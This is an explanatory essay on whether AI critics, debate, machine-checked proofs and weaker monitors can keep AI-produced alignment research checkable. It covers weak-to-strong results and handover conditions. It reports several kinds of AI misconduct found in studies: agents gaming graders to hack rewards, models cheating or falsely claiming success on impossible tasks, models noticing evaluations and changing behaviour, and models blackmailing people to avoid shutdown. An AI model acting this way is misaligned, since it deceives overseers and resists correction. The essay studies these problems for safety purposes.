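# How far AI review, formal proofs and trusted weaker models can extend human checking of alignment research

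## What people check when AI does alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. Jan Leike leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike reports that by January 2026 AI was writing almost all the research code at the company and doing most of the reading of transcripts (records of what a model did during a test).

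People still decide which results to believe. The checkable period is the time during which they can, with whatever help they have, tell sound AI-produced alignment research from unsound. Its length matters because an error in this field may come to light too late. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how that could happen. A developer uses one generation of AI to study whether the next is safe, reviewers miss a mistake, and the developer deploys a system that it wrongly believes to be safe. This could happen even if no human or AI intended the mistake.

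### What the research produces

Much of the output is code that trains a model, runs a test or analyses data. A reviewer can read the code, run it, and compare what it does with what its author says it does. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that would reduce ten common failures in smaller models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth). The agents produced far more methods than people could rerun, so each agent had to write a short paper on its method before it saw any result. A monitoring model then compared the paper with the code. It rejected the method if the two differed in substance or if the paper left out something a reader would need to repeat the run.

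Code that runs correctly can still carry out a bad experiment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests a model for scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective) and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can see what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a human reviewer might not think to look for it. Reviewers also have to allow for luck. Chen and colleagues point out that the figure they report for their best method is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, and such a maximum tends to overstate how good the method is. Testing the method again on data that wasn't used to select it corrects for this.

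People also check whether an evaluation's score tracks the property they care about, since a plausible score may not. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan, 2026) reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide, which does well on a test that counts refusals but fails the person who needed help. Anthropic also acknowledges in its 2026 risk report, summarised in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026), that its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) thinks that designing evaluations is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research, and would class it with theory for purposes of automation.

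Some alignment research consists of theorems, for which reviewers check the steps of the proof and whether the assumptions fit any real AI system. Other work consists of arguments, for instance about which dangers to expect or which research strategy to follow. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls this conceptual research and notes that reviewers can do little to evaluate it except think and argue about it. No experiment settles who was right, at least not before somebody has to act on the answer.

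All of this feeds into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next AI system is to be safe. It may be a long report or one person's considered opinion. Anthropic publishes a version of this assessment, and in August 2026 the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour in its models from "very low" to "low", as the Japanese news site ITmedia (2026) reported. Anyone checking such a rating must judge how much each piece of evidence counts and whether the pieces are independent, since ten reassuring papers that share an assumption may count as little more than one.

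### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

These products differ in how far a reviewer can rely on a clear standard. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, terms they take from Leike. A crisp task has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. An example is writing a program that computes a model's error rate on a fixed set of questions.

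A fuzzy task is one whose result somebody must judge, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. In alignment, one example is reading a transcript and deciding whether the model misled its user or merely expressed itself badly. Fuzzy tasks can be easy. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to write down the rule they use, and many transcripts are just as easy to judge.

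The trouble lies with hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Suppose researchers deliberately train a small model to deceive, find a technique that exposes the deception, and then ask how much this tells them about a much more capable system that nobody trained to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues regard questions of this kind as hard to supervise. The word "systematically" is doing the work in the definition. If reviewers erred at random, a developer could ask more of them and the errors would largely cancel out; if they all lean the same way, a larger panel will only be more confident. (Whether this defeats checking altogether is a matter of dispute.)

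In practice, a single piece of work mixes these categories. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour does many tasks that look crisp, but it also decides which behaviours to look for, how to build the test scenario and how to interpret an ambiguous reply.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. People can hope to supervise a system more able than themselves because a good deal of intellectual work is also much easier to check than to do.

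Proofs are much easier to check than to find. A mathematician may spend years on dead ends, but the reader only has to confirm that each line follows from the ones before. Carlsmith observes that people have historically done decently well at judging whether mathematics is correct, even without software. If the proof is written in a formal language, a computer can confirm the steps, but the reader still has to judge whether the theorem is the one people wanted proved.

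Programs have only part of the advantage. Running a program is quick, and a failed test shows that something is wrong, but a passed test shows much less because it covers only the inputs that someone thought to try.

Judging what an experiment means may be almost as hard for a reviewer as for the author. The reviewer has to weigh the same considerations, has no quick test to settle the question, and may share the author's blind spots. A dispute from 2026 is an example. Researchers at Anthropic measured how consistent AI errors are over repeated attempts at the same problem and found that errors grow more scattered as tasks get harder. They concluded that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, takes the measurements seriously but denies that they support the conclusion, a disagreement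 that recomputing the statistics would not settle. Kinne also argues that peer review in machine learning tests the mathematics but not the concepts it is supposed to support.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave a team of Claude agents an open alignment problem with a numerical score. They report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than devising the solutions would have. This is their impression, not a timed comparison, and the task was chosen because its results are easy to grade. They also expect that harder-to-verify ideas will eventually appear if developers optimise only for the score.

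### When the score misleads

A score is the easiest check, but it is vulnerable to reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. In the study by Wen and colleagues, agents had to label data without access to the correct labels, but they could submit answers to a grading service as often as they liked. Some of them changed a single answer, checked whether the score rose, and worked out the correct label from that. On a coding task, where they were meant to train a model to recognise correct programs, they ran the programs instead. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

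Later safeguards made cheating rarer but did not end it. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Reward hacking can occur whenever the grader rewards something other than what the researcher wants, even if the agent has no hidden plan, and the result looks like success.

### Four aids to checking

Researchers have proposed four main ways to stretch human checking further.

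An AI critic is a model that points out flaws in a piece of work to help a judge (a person or a model) decide whether the work is correct. The hope is that confirming a flaw takes less skill than finding it.

In a debate, AIs argue against each other before a less able judge. If each side exposes the other's errors, the judge may have to settle only the one step that the whole case depends on.

A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language, and a computer program verifies it line by line. People then need to check only whether the specification, the exact statement being proved, captures what they care about.

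In supervision by a trusted weaker model, an AI less capable than the one under review does some of the reviewing. It can read far more than people can, and it can also supply labels or feedback that developers use to train the stronger model.

A weaker model is "trusted" if its developers are confident that it will not work against them by knowingly approving bad work or hiding what it has noticed. It can still approve bad work by mistake, as an honest first-year student might when marking a doctoral thesis. Even a model that does not scheme, as Bowkis and colleagues define scheming, may occasionally hack its rewards.

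The word also does not cover every AI monitor. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 monitored agents that were also Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor was no weaker than the system it monitored. In its August 2026 summary of the work, Anthropic is cautiously confident in that arrangement because the model's attempts to misbehave still tend to show up in its written reasoning.

### How to score a checking method

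These aids are hard to test, because checking a judge's verdict requires knowing the right answer, and the aids are meant for cases in which nobody knows it.

Researchers get round this by using questions whose answers they know and creating an artificial capability gap, a difference in ability between the judge and the system under review. They may replace the human supervisor with a weaker model, or use sandwiching, in which non-experts work with a model that knows more than they do and experts score the result. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends, so that the answers exist but are not in that data. All these experiments show only how a method performs where the truth is known, so somebody still has to argue that the findings carry over to cases where it is not.

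To express the results, many studies use the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced. It is the share of the distance between a baseline and a ceiling that a method closes:

PGR = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

Suppose a weak model labels 60 per cent of cases correctly. A strong model trained on those labels reaches 75 per cent, and the same strong model trained on correct labels reaches 80. The method gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

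The number is hard to interpret without knowing which baseline and ceiling a paper used. Burns and colleagues use the weak supervisor as the baseline and the strong model trained on correct labels as the ceiling. Chen and colleagues use a fraction of the same form, but their baseline is the target model before any training and their ceiling is a perfect score. With a ceiling of 100 per cent, the method in the example would get 15/40, or about 0.38, for the same performance. A paper that kept the ceiling at 80 per cent but started from a better baseline, say 70 per cent, would report 0.5.

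The choice of ceiling can greatly change how far a method appears to fall short. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies models that learn from weak supervision on one kind of data and are then applied to another. Its best method averaged 5.45 points below a model trained on correct labels for the new data, but only 0.23 points below one trained on correct labels for the old data.

A PGR has no meaning when the weak model scores above the supposed ceiling, because the gap to be closed is negative. This happened in one comparison in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), where the weak model scored 89.4 per cent on a test of commonsense reasoning and the supposed ceiling was 89.1. A PGR is also unreliable when the gap is positive but small. With a baseline of 79 and a ceiling of 80, a single point of noise is enough to move the result from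 0 to 1.

A method with a high PGR can also make many errors. The method in the first example recovered three quarters of the gap but still got one case in four wrong.

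## The view that assisted checking can last until AI researchers have earned trust

The optimistic case sets an easier goal than aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike accepts that this problem is unsolved and may turn out to be extremely difficult, but he argues that people don't have to solve it themselves. They only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust, even more than themselves, to do it well. If people could eventually have worked out how to align a superintelligence, a model with equal research ability can too.

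The period in which people can check the research then has to last only until such a model exists and they have good grounds for trusting it. Leike expects it to last that long because alignment research is the overseers' own field, so they should be able to understand what a human-level AI researcher is doing.

Carlsmith reaches a similar position by another route. The argument they share has roughly these steps:

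1. Critics, debaters and AI monitors are themselves models, so they get better as models do.
2. Much useful alignment research is crisp, or at least open to experiment, and people with such help can check it.
3. Some of that research improves the aids, so people can check fuzzier work as well.
4. People hand over the remaining work once the evidence shows that an AI researcher is competent and trustworthy.

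Neither of them is sure of every step.

### Leike's case for a human-level AI researcher

Leike is confident partly because Anthropic's models improved quickly in 2025 on automated audits, which he considers the best available measure of alignment. In an audit, one model sets up a scenario and tries to make the model under test misbehave, and another model scores the transcript. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, did much better than the Claude models released in May. Simple remedies often worked. For example, some earlier models would blackmail people to avoid a shutdown, and Anthropic almost eliminated this behaviour with some extra training data.

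In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that good behaviour in a chatbot or a limited assistant is very little evidence of how a more capable system would behave when working on its own. Leike similarly concedes that current work is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models write.

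Leike plans to make as much of the research as possible measurable. Researchers already score weak-to-strong supervision by how much of the performance gap it recovers, and production models by automated audits. They test control methods, which are meant to prevent harm from a model that may be misaligned, by having other models attack them. Where no score exists, Leike would write a rubric, let AI researchers optimise against it, and keep refining it until it was hard to hack. The weakness is that people can fix only the hacks they notice.

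That leaves research taste, the judgement of which questions and results are worth pursuing. Leike suggests making up for poor taste with volume, by letting the models try many things, filtering the findings, and having the models replicate the most interesting ones many times. Replication helps rule out results that were due to luck, but a badly framed experiment can give the same misleading result each time.

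Leike is least sure about hard fuzzy tasks. His team spent much of 2025 studying how to oversee them and made little progress. He doesn't really know why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks the team has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques don't help. He also considers automated alignment research a hard fuzzy task, but is betting that researchers can make enough of it measurable.

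In January, Leike wrote that decisions based on taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's research time. In April, he wrote in a post on X that most alignment research isn't very crisp and takes taste to evaluate (Leike, 2026). Both can be true, since a decision that takes an afternoon may settle whether three months of engineering were worth doing. The April remark matters more for checking. It was also his reason for starting AI researchers on a problem in weak supervision, where progress would let them take on fuzzier work. Nine Claude agents beat the human team on that problem, though The Decoder reported that the gain vanished in production.

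### Why Carlsmith compares the work to normal science

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, they mostly ask whether a number improved. In what he calls normal science, such as biology or physics, they also ask whether an experiment was well conducted, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what it predicts. These questions are fuzzier, but scientists have made clear progress on them and often agree about the answers. Carlsmith credits this to experiments, which keep correcting ideas, and to mathematics, which gives people a reliable way to check some of the reasoning, but conceptual research can't rely on either.

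He thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science. Examples include Burns and colleagues' test of whether weak supervision brings out a strong model's abilities, and work in which researchers give a model a hidden objective and see which auditing techniques find it. Alignment researchers even have an advantage over neuroscientists, who are limited in what they can do to a living brain. Alignment researchers can inspect a model's internals, change them, and rerun the experiment at computer speed.

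Carlsmith also sets the checkers a fairly modest task. They need to recognise work at the level of top human experts, which should be much easier than judging the work of a superintelligence. Companies that hope to automate biology or their own AI research face similar problems of evaluation and have money to spend on better methods. But he cautions that a flawed safety argument may not allow a second attempt, whereas a flawed experiment on capabilities may waste a training run. Companies may also solve the problem for biology too late to help.

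Carlsmith himself points out a gap in the comparison with human science. People who review a colleague's paper usually know that the colleague was trying to get things right. They have less evidence of that for an AI, so reading its paper just as carefully gives them less assurance.

Cotton-Barratt instead divides alignment work into three types according to what it would take to automate them. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once somebody has settled what to aim for. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it. Direct alignment work means making a particular system more aligned, for instance by carefully auditing its training data. He compares direct work to engineering and empirical research to science.

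He expects AI to take over empirical research first, because it needs nearly the same skills as the capabilities research that companies are already automating. He therefore sees little reason to speed it up, and more reason to improve the measures that this research will aim at. Carlsmith and Cotton-Barratt agree on which work AI will do well first. But if choosing a measure is itself conceptual work, the experiments depend from the start on the kind of judgement that is hardest to check.

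### Ten failures that researchers could already measure

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues shows what AI researchers can do when the measures already exist. For each of the ten alignment failures, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and received a score. Each could read the others' results and build on their code. The rules forbade an agent to copy behaviour from itself or a stronger model, or to use benchmark data for training.

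Chen and colleagues scored each failure on three to five benchmarks. The set for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, covered three styles of attack. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 80 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53 per cent but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore had to make progress on every benchmark to score well. The researchers also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

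The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, with the lowest figure for sycophancy and the highest for reward hacking. The agents had optimised for these benchmarks, so the other tests are more informative. On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Variety in the original benchmarks seems to have mattered, because agents that optimised for only one of them did not find a method that generalised.

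For the remaining tests, Chen and colleagues chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark. They audited it with Petri, a tool for automated audits that last several turns of conversation, and it beat the untrained model on almost every failure at almost every length. This is the cleanest result in the study, since nobody had used Petri to choose the method. The methods also remained effective on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had worked on, although these had at most about 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

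For comparison, 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. In its summary, Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average and the human proposals 20 per cent. However, the agents' figure averages the best result of each search, while the human figure averages all the proposals. The agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

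The people also had no chance to test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents typically tried well over a hundred. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for dividing the work so that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. The agents may need little guidance in their search. They did no better in 30 further runs that started from a human idea than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

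One experiment came closer to what Leike has in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65 per cent of the gap on a Petri audit, against 72 per cent for the released model. This time Sonnet 5 was optimising for Petri, so the audit was not an independent test. The two models also had similar scores on an index of general capability, 156 and 158, so the result is weak evidence about larger capability gaps.

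Chen and colleagues consider this kind of work comparatively safe to automate. They share Bowkis and colleagues' worry about hard-to-supervise tasks, but point out that here an objective benchmark shows whether a fix works. Some of the benchmarks are not fully objective, since a language model grades the answers, but the researchers set the standard in advance and anyone can rerun the test.

For the same reason, the study doesn't test fuzzy work. Before the agents started, people had decided which failures to study, what would count as an instance of each, and which benchmarks were valid. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They add that some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark, which would leave the agents with nothing to optimise.

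### Using experiments to improve the checking of arguments

Carlsmith proposes experiments to find out which methods of checking fuzzy work are reliable. In one, a form of sandwiching, a developer keeps recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields then try to reproduce those results using the model, with debate or some other aid.

Researchers could run similar experiments on conceptual work, though good ones are harder to design. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people who missed them on their own find them with AI help. They could also test forecasts against events after a model's training data ends. An AI that did empirical research as well as top experts could run many such experiments and propose new aids to try.

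Researchers can also study the AI that did the work. Say they can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. Carlsmith would treat success as evidence about how it will do on level 3. This assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is much like the step from 1 to 2. The assumption fails if the AI behaves well only on problems it knows people can grade.

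Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research. To him, people seem to have a weak record of judging philosophy, predictions about the future and political arguments, and disagreements in these fields last a long time. He finds the level of disagreement a reason for pessimism, even though philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as good work when they disagree about the answers. The aids may also not extend human checking far enough. He doubts that a huge team of untrained online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even if they split up the task and listened to AIs debate it. Human experts might be just as unable to evaluate superhuman research.

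How much this matters depends on how much conceptual research people need to do before they have a good AI researcher. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they can build one without major conceptual advances that no experiment could test. But someone must still combine the experimental results into an overall safety assessment, which he regards as at least partly conceptual. The last judgement before people trust the AI researcher therefore involves the kind of judgement he trusts least, and critics of the optimistic view expect undetected errors to cause harm at that step.

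### What a handover requires

Carlsmith wants to first build an AI researcher that would match or exceed top human experts, though people might still supervise it. He contrasts this with the milestone that Joshua Clymer has analysed, an AI that people trust to replace human researchers. Such a handover could happen gradually. People may go on approving every decision long after there is too much work for them to notice anything wrong.

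Clymer gives two conditions that would together make a handover safer than continued human oversight. The first is that the AI must be better than the people it replaces at everything the task demands, including working out where it might be wrong. Developers could learn a good deal about this by working alongside the AI for several months. They could also remove a year of safety research from its training data and see whether it rediscovers the results.

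The other condition is trust, which requires the AI to be about as safe as it looks and to stay that way until it has finished the task. Clymer expects this to be harder to verify. A model that behaves well in tests will probably behave well in similar work, unless it is faking good behaviour. But the task might amount to years of research, and a realistic test of that length would be very expensive. One way round this is to go in small steps, with AIs testing and correcting their successors before errors build up. Clymer doesn't claim to know whether errors would stay small.

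Another of Clymer's proposals relies directly on assisted checking. While people are still supervising, AIs do several years' worth of research on whether to hand over, and present it so that a reader can check each claim against its evidence and assumptions. People then sample the work, asking whether the AIs considered a certain objection or ran a certain experiment, and monitors point them to the most suspicious parts. If more human-supervised research seems unlikely to change the conclusion, they accept it. This sampling should catch careless work, but it is less suited to catching a mistaken assumption that runs through all the research, because the assumption may look reasonable wherever the reader checks.

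A handover can also meet both conditions and still be dangerous, because Clymer's standard is relative. If human oversight has almost stopped working, an AI can be the safer choice without being very safe.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends handing over to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, and predicts that control will become infeasible once AIs are capable enough. Developers who wait for better evidence may therefore need to hold back capabilities. Carlsmith wants that restraint to continue even after AI has taken over alignment research, because he thinks rushing the work while capabilities are growing explosively would be extremely dangerous.

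## The view that checking fails where judgement is needed

The optimistic case ends with someone weighing the evidence and deciding that an AI system is safe enough to trust. Bowkis and colleagues think human checking is weakest at this step. They argue that AI researchers could work honestly throughout and still produce an overall safety assessment that is convincing but badly wrong.

They picture AI development as a chain in which each agent helps assess the next one, which then joins the research on its successor. The first agent has to be safe, and each step has to be small enough for the current agent to manage. If the new agent will do alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether people can check that research well enough to assess the agent after it.

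Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that such a programme could fail while everyone involved believes it has succeeded. They set aside the cases where an agent sabotages it and where nobody finds a way to align the next agent. In the second case, the developer at least knows that it has failed and can hold off.

### Where the judgement comes in

A company that wants a model to program better can train it, run a benchmark, change something and try again. The benchmark measures roughly what the company wants. Alignment researchers want to know whether a very capable model would do serious harm if it had the chance, and they can't safely give it the chance and watch. They study proxies instead, such as honesty tests, signals inside the network, or experiments on weaker and safer models. Someone then has to judge how much each proxy reveals about what the very capable model would do.

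Ryan quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. Scores can change with details as small as whether a question is multiple-choice. A model may also handle the first message of a conversation well but go wrong by the fifth, which a one-question test can't detect.

People currently make most of the important judgements. They set the targets, decide how far a result holds outside the experiment, and put the assessment together. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over more of this work, until agents invent the metrics and draft the assessments, and people read the results as a funding body reads the results of a grant. If nobody noticed a flaw in an agent's metric, the flaw would carry into all the later research that optimised for that metric. Someone also has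 to judge whether the research as a whole is broad enough, since a collection of sound papers can leave out the most important danger.

### Five reasons why AI errors could be harder to spot

Alignment research done by humans has errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers will find the errors in research done by AI harder to see.

They call the first "optimisation pressure". Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others. Suppose a model makes two kinds of error equally often and reviewers can see only one kind. Training on their feedback removes that kind, so the work has half as many errors, but reviewers who used to catch half the errors now catch none of those that remain. Human researchers also learn to please referees, though not nearly as thoroughly.

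There is some sign of this already. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings. In his Hinton Lectures, he warns that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by learning to cheat more cleverly (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. The file named "scheming_test.py" is one example, though it is easy to fix once somebody notices it. Subtler leaks are possible because models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from slight clues. The wording of a test could reveal its purpose to the model being tested, and a human reviewer wouldn't think to check for that.

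People can't follow some arguments at all. A method for aligning a superintelligence might depend on concepts that people don't have, or on rules of thumb that an agent picked up from more data than anyone could read. This may be the most serious of the five reasons, but it should also take effect well after the other four. Leike's plan requires people to check an AI about as good at research as they are, and they should be able to follow most of that AI's arguments.

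The fourth reason is that AI research is more uniform than human research. Ten human teams have different training and favourite methods, whereas ten copies of an agent share the same weights, training data and any bias in the reward used to train them. The copies are therefore liable to make the same mistake, and an AI judge built in the same way may miss it too.

Finally, agents can produce a lot of research quickly, which means more errors in total and less time to look for each one. The larger body of evidence also has more places where two results can depend on each other without anyone noticing.

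Bowkis and colleagues support the argument with examples of current models producing false but compelling mathematical proofs and overselling incomplete work. They also cite results from impossible tasks, where the only honest course is to report failure. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45 per cent of the time by default. In 29 per cent of samples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had completed an impossible task.

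The testers knew that these tasks were impossible, so they could recognise a false report of success. The figures are good evidence that models will readily produce work that only looks finished, but much weaker evidence of how often such work would get past a reviewer who didn't know the answer. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can catch many of these errors fairly easily today. They expect more trouble on harder tasks, where the behaviour seems to get worse. They predict that AI research could have more errors than human research even after review, but they don't directly compare the two.

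### Why repeated attempts may not correct the errors

Science has recovered from many bad judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Physics recovered because researchers kept building on its ideas, and work based on the wrong ones eventually failed. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this process works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, and that a field can also become less reliable over time.

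Einstein's theory came eighteen years after Michelson and Morley's result, and nobody was harmed in the meantime. In alignment, people may discover that an assessment was over-optimistic by deploying a misaligned system. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time.

An optimist can reply that mistakes will usually show up early, in small, harmless ways. Anthropic's models blackmailed people in tests, for example, and the company trained away nearly all of that behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, partly because the models tend to state their intentions in their written reasoning. But they doubt that methods developed under these conditions will still work on models more capable than people.

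Early signs also help only if somebody recognises them. Christiano said that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong, according to the excerpts in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, by thezvi.

### Adding up ten reassuring papers

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same assumption.

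Say that each paper comes out reassuring with probability 0.9 if the next model is safe and 0.3 if it is unsafe. Before reading any of them, the assessor considers the two equally likely. A reassuring paper is three times as probable if the model is safe, so each one multiplies the odds of safety by three. If the papers are independent, ten of them give odds of

3¹⁰ : 1 = 59,049 : 1

and the chance that the model is unsafe is about 1 in 59,000.

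Now suppose that all ten papers depend on a particular theory of why AI agents behave as they do, and that there is a 20 per cent chance that the theory is false. If it is false, the experiments can't distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one, and each paper is reassuring with probability 0.9 either way. A safe model still yields ten reassuring papers with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. An unsafe model can now do so in two ways, by luck when the theory is true or quite easily when it is false:

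P(ten reassuring papers | unsafe) = 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.000005 + 0.0697 ≈ 0.0697

P(unsafe | ten reassuring papers) ≈ 0.0697 / (0.349 + 0.0697) ≈ 0.167

That is 1 in 6. The assessor has read the same ten papers in both cases, and almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the theory is false.

| Reassuring papers | Chance of an unsafe model if the papers are independent | The same chance if a shared assumption may be false |
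|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 32% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 17% |

After about five papers, more of the same kind make hardly any difference, and even a hundred would leave the risk at 1 in 6. Testing the theory would be far more useful. If the assessor could reduce the chance that it is false from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, the same ten papers would lower the risk to about 1 in 51.

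If the papers all agree, that is also a reason to doubt the theory. Ten reassuring results raise the probability that it is false from 20 to 33 per cent, because a true theory makes such results likely only if the model is safe, while a false one makes them equally likely whether the model is safe or unsafe.

This assessor's task is fairly easy because they know about the shared assumption and can quantify it. Bowkis and colleagues expect some dependencies to be unknown. These could come from the agents, from biases that human reviewers share, or from methods that the whole field uses.

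Comparing the papers two at a time may not reveal dependencies among them. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and notes how each lands and whether they match. Any two of these three facts are independent of each other, but any two together determine the third. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned gradient hacking, which means behaving in ways that steer how training changes it, every paper that had assumed this couldn't happen would fail at the same time.

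A developer might try to avoid the problem by having an agent pick the few papers that matter most. This would leave fewer correlations to worry about, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement of what matters.

### An assessment that outsiders checked

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a real example of an overall safety assessment. In it, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low". The report covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a review of the misalignment section on 20 October.

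thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* sums up METR's review of Anthropic's report as questioning the method but affirming the conclusion. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

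Limited capability is a reasonable ground for calling a model safe, and reviewers can test a model's abilities more easily than its motives. But this ground weakens as models become more capable. It also helps little when a developer wants to hand over alignment research, because the developer would be choosing the model for its capability.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report could have overestimated the monitoring.

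METR had checked Anthropic's work before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic sent a revised version during the review. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models posed little catastrophic risk by automating AI research and development, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. These reviews count somewhat against the gloomier reading of Bowkis and colleagues, because human experts could still recognise that an argument was inadequate even when its conclusion was probably right, although they were judging models whose limits they could still see.

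### The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Irving

Geoffrey Irving, who wrote the paper with Bowkis and two others, is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. He is far from the most pessimistic person in the field. At the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence is likely to be lethal.

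Yudkowsky and Irving began by taking turns to state beliefs that the other might reject, holding a hand high or low to show how much they disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of a superintelligence, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving indicated strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky helped to write, states the pessimistic case more fully. It argues that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals of its own, and that these would very probably be the wrong ones. It predicts human extinction if researchers build one with anything like current understanding or methods. On this view, better checking of alignment research wouldn't be enough to prevent that, and the paper calls for an aggressive policy response.

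They also expect AI to spend little time at human level. Within about a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Leike's plan depends on a period in which an AI researcher is good enough to help and people can still follow its work, and that period would be very short if research ability rose as fast. Go may be a poor guide, because every game ends with a clear winner and a program can learn from millions of them. Hard-to-supervise research has no such signal, so AI might improve at it much more slowly. That would be only partly reassuring, since capabilities with good benchmarks could keep improving quickly.

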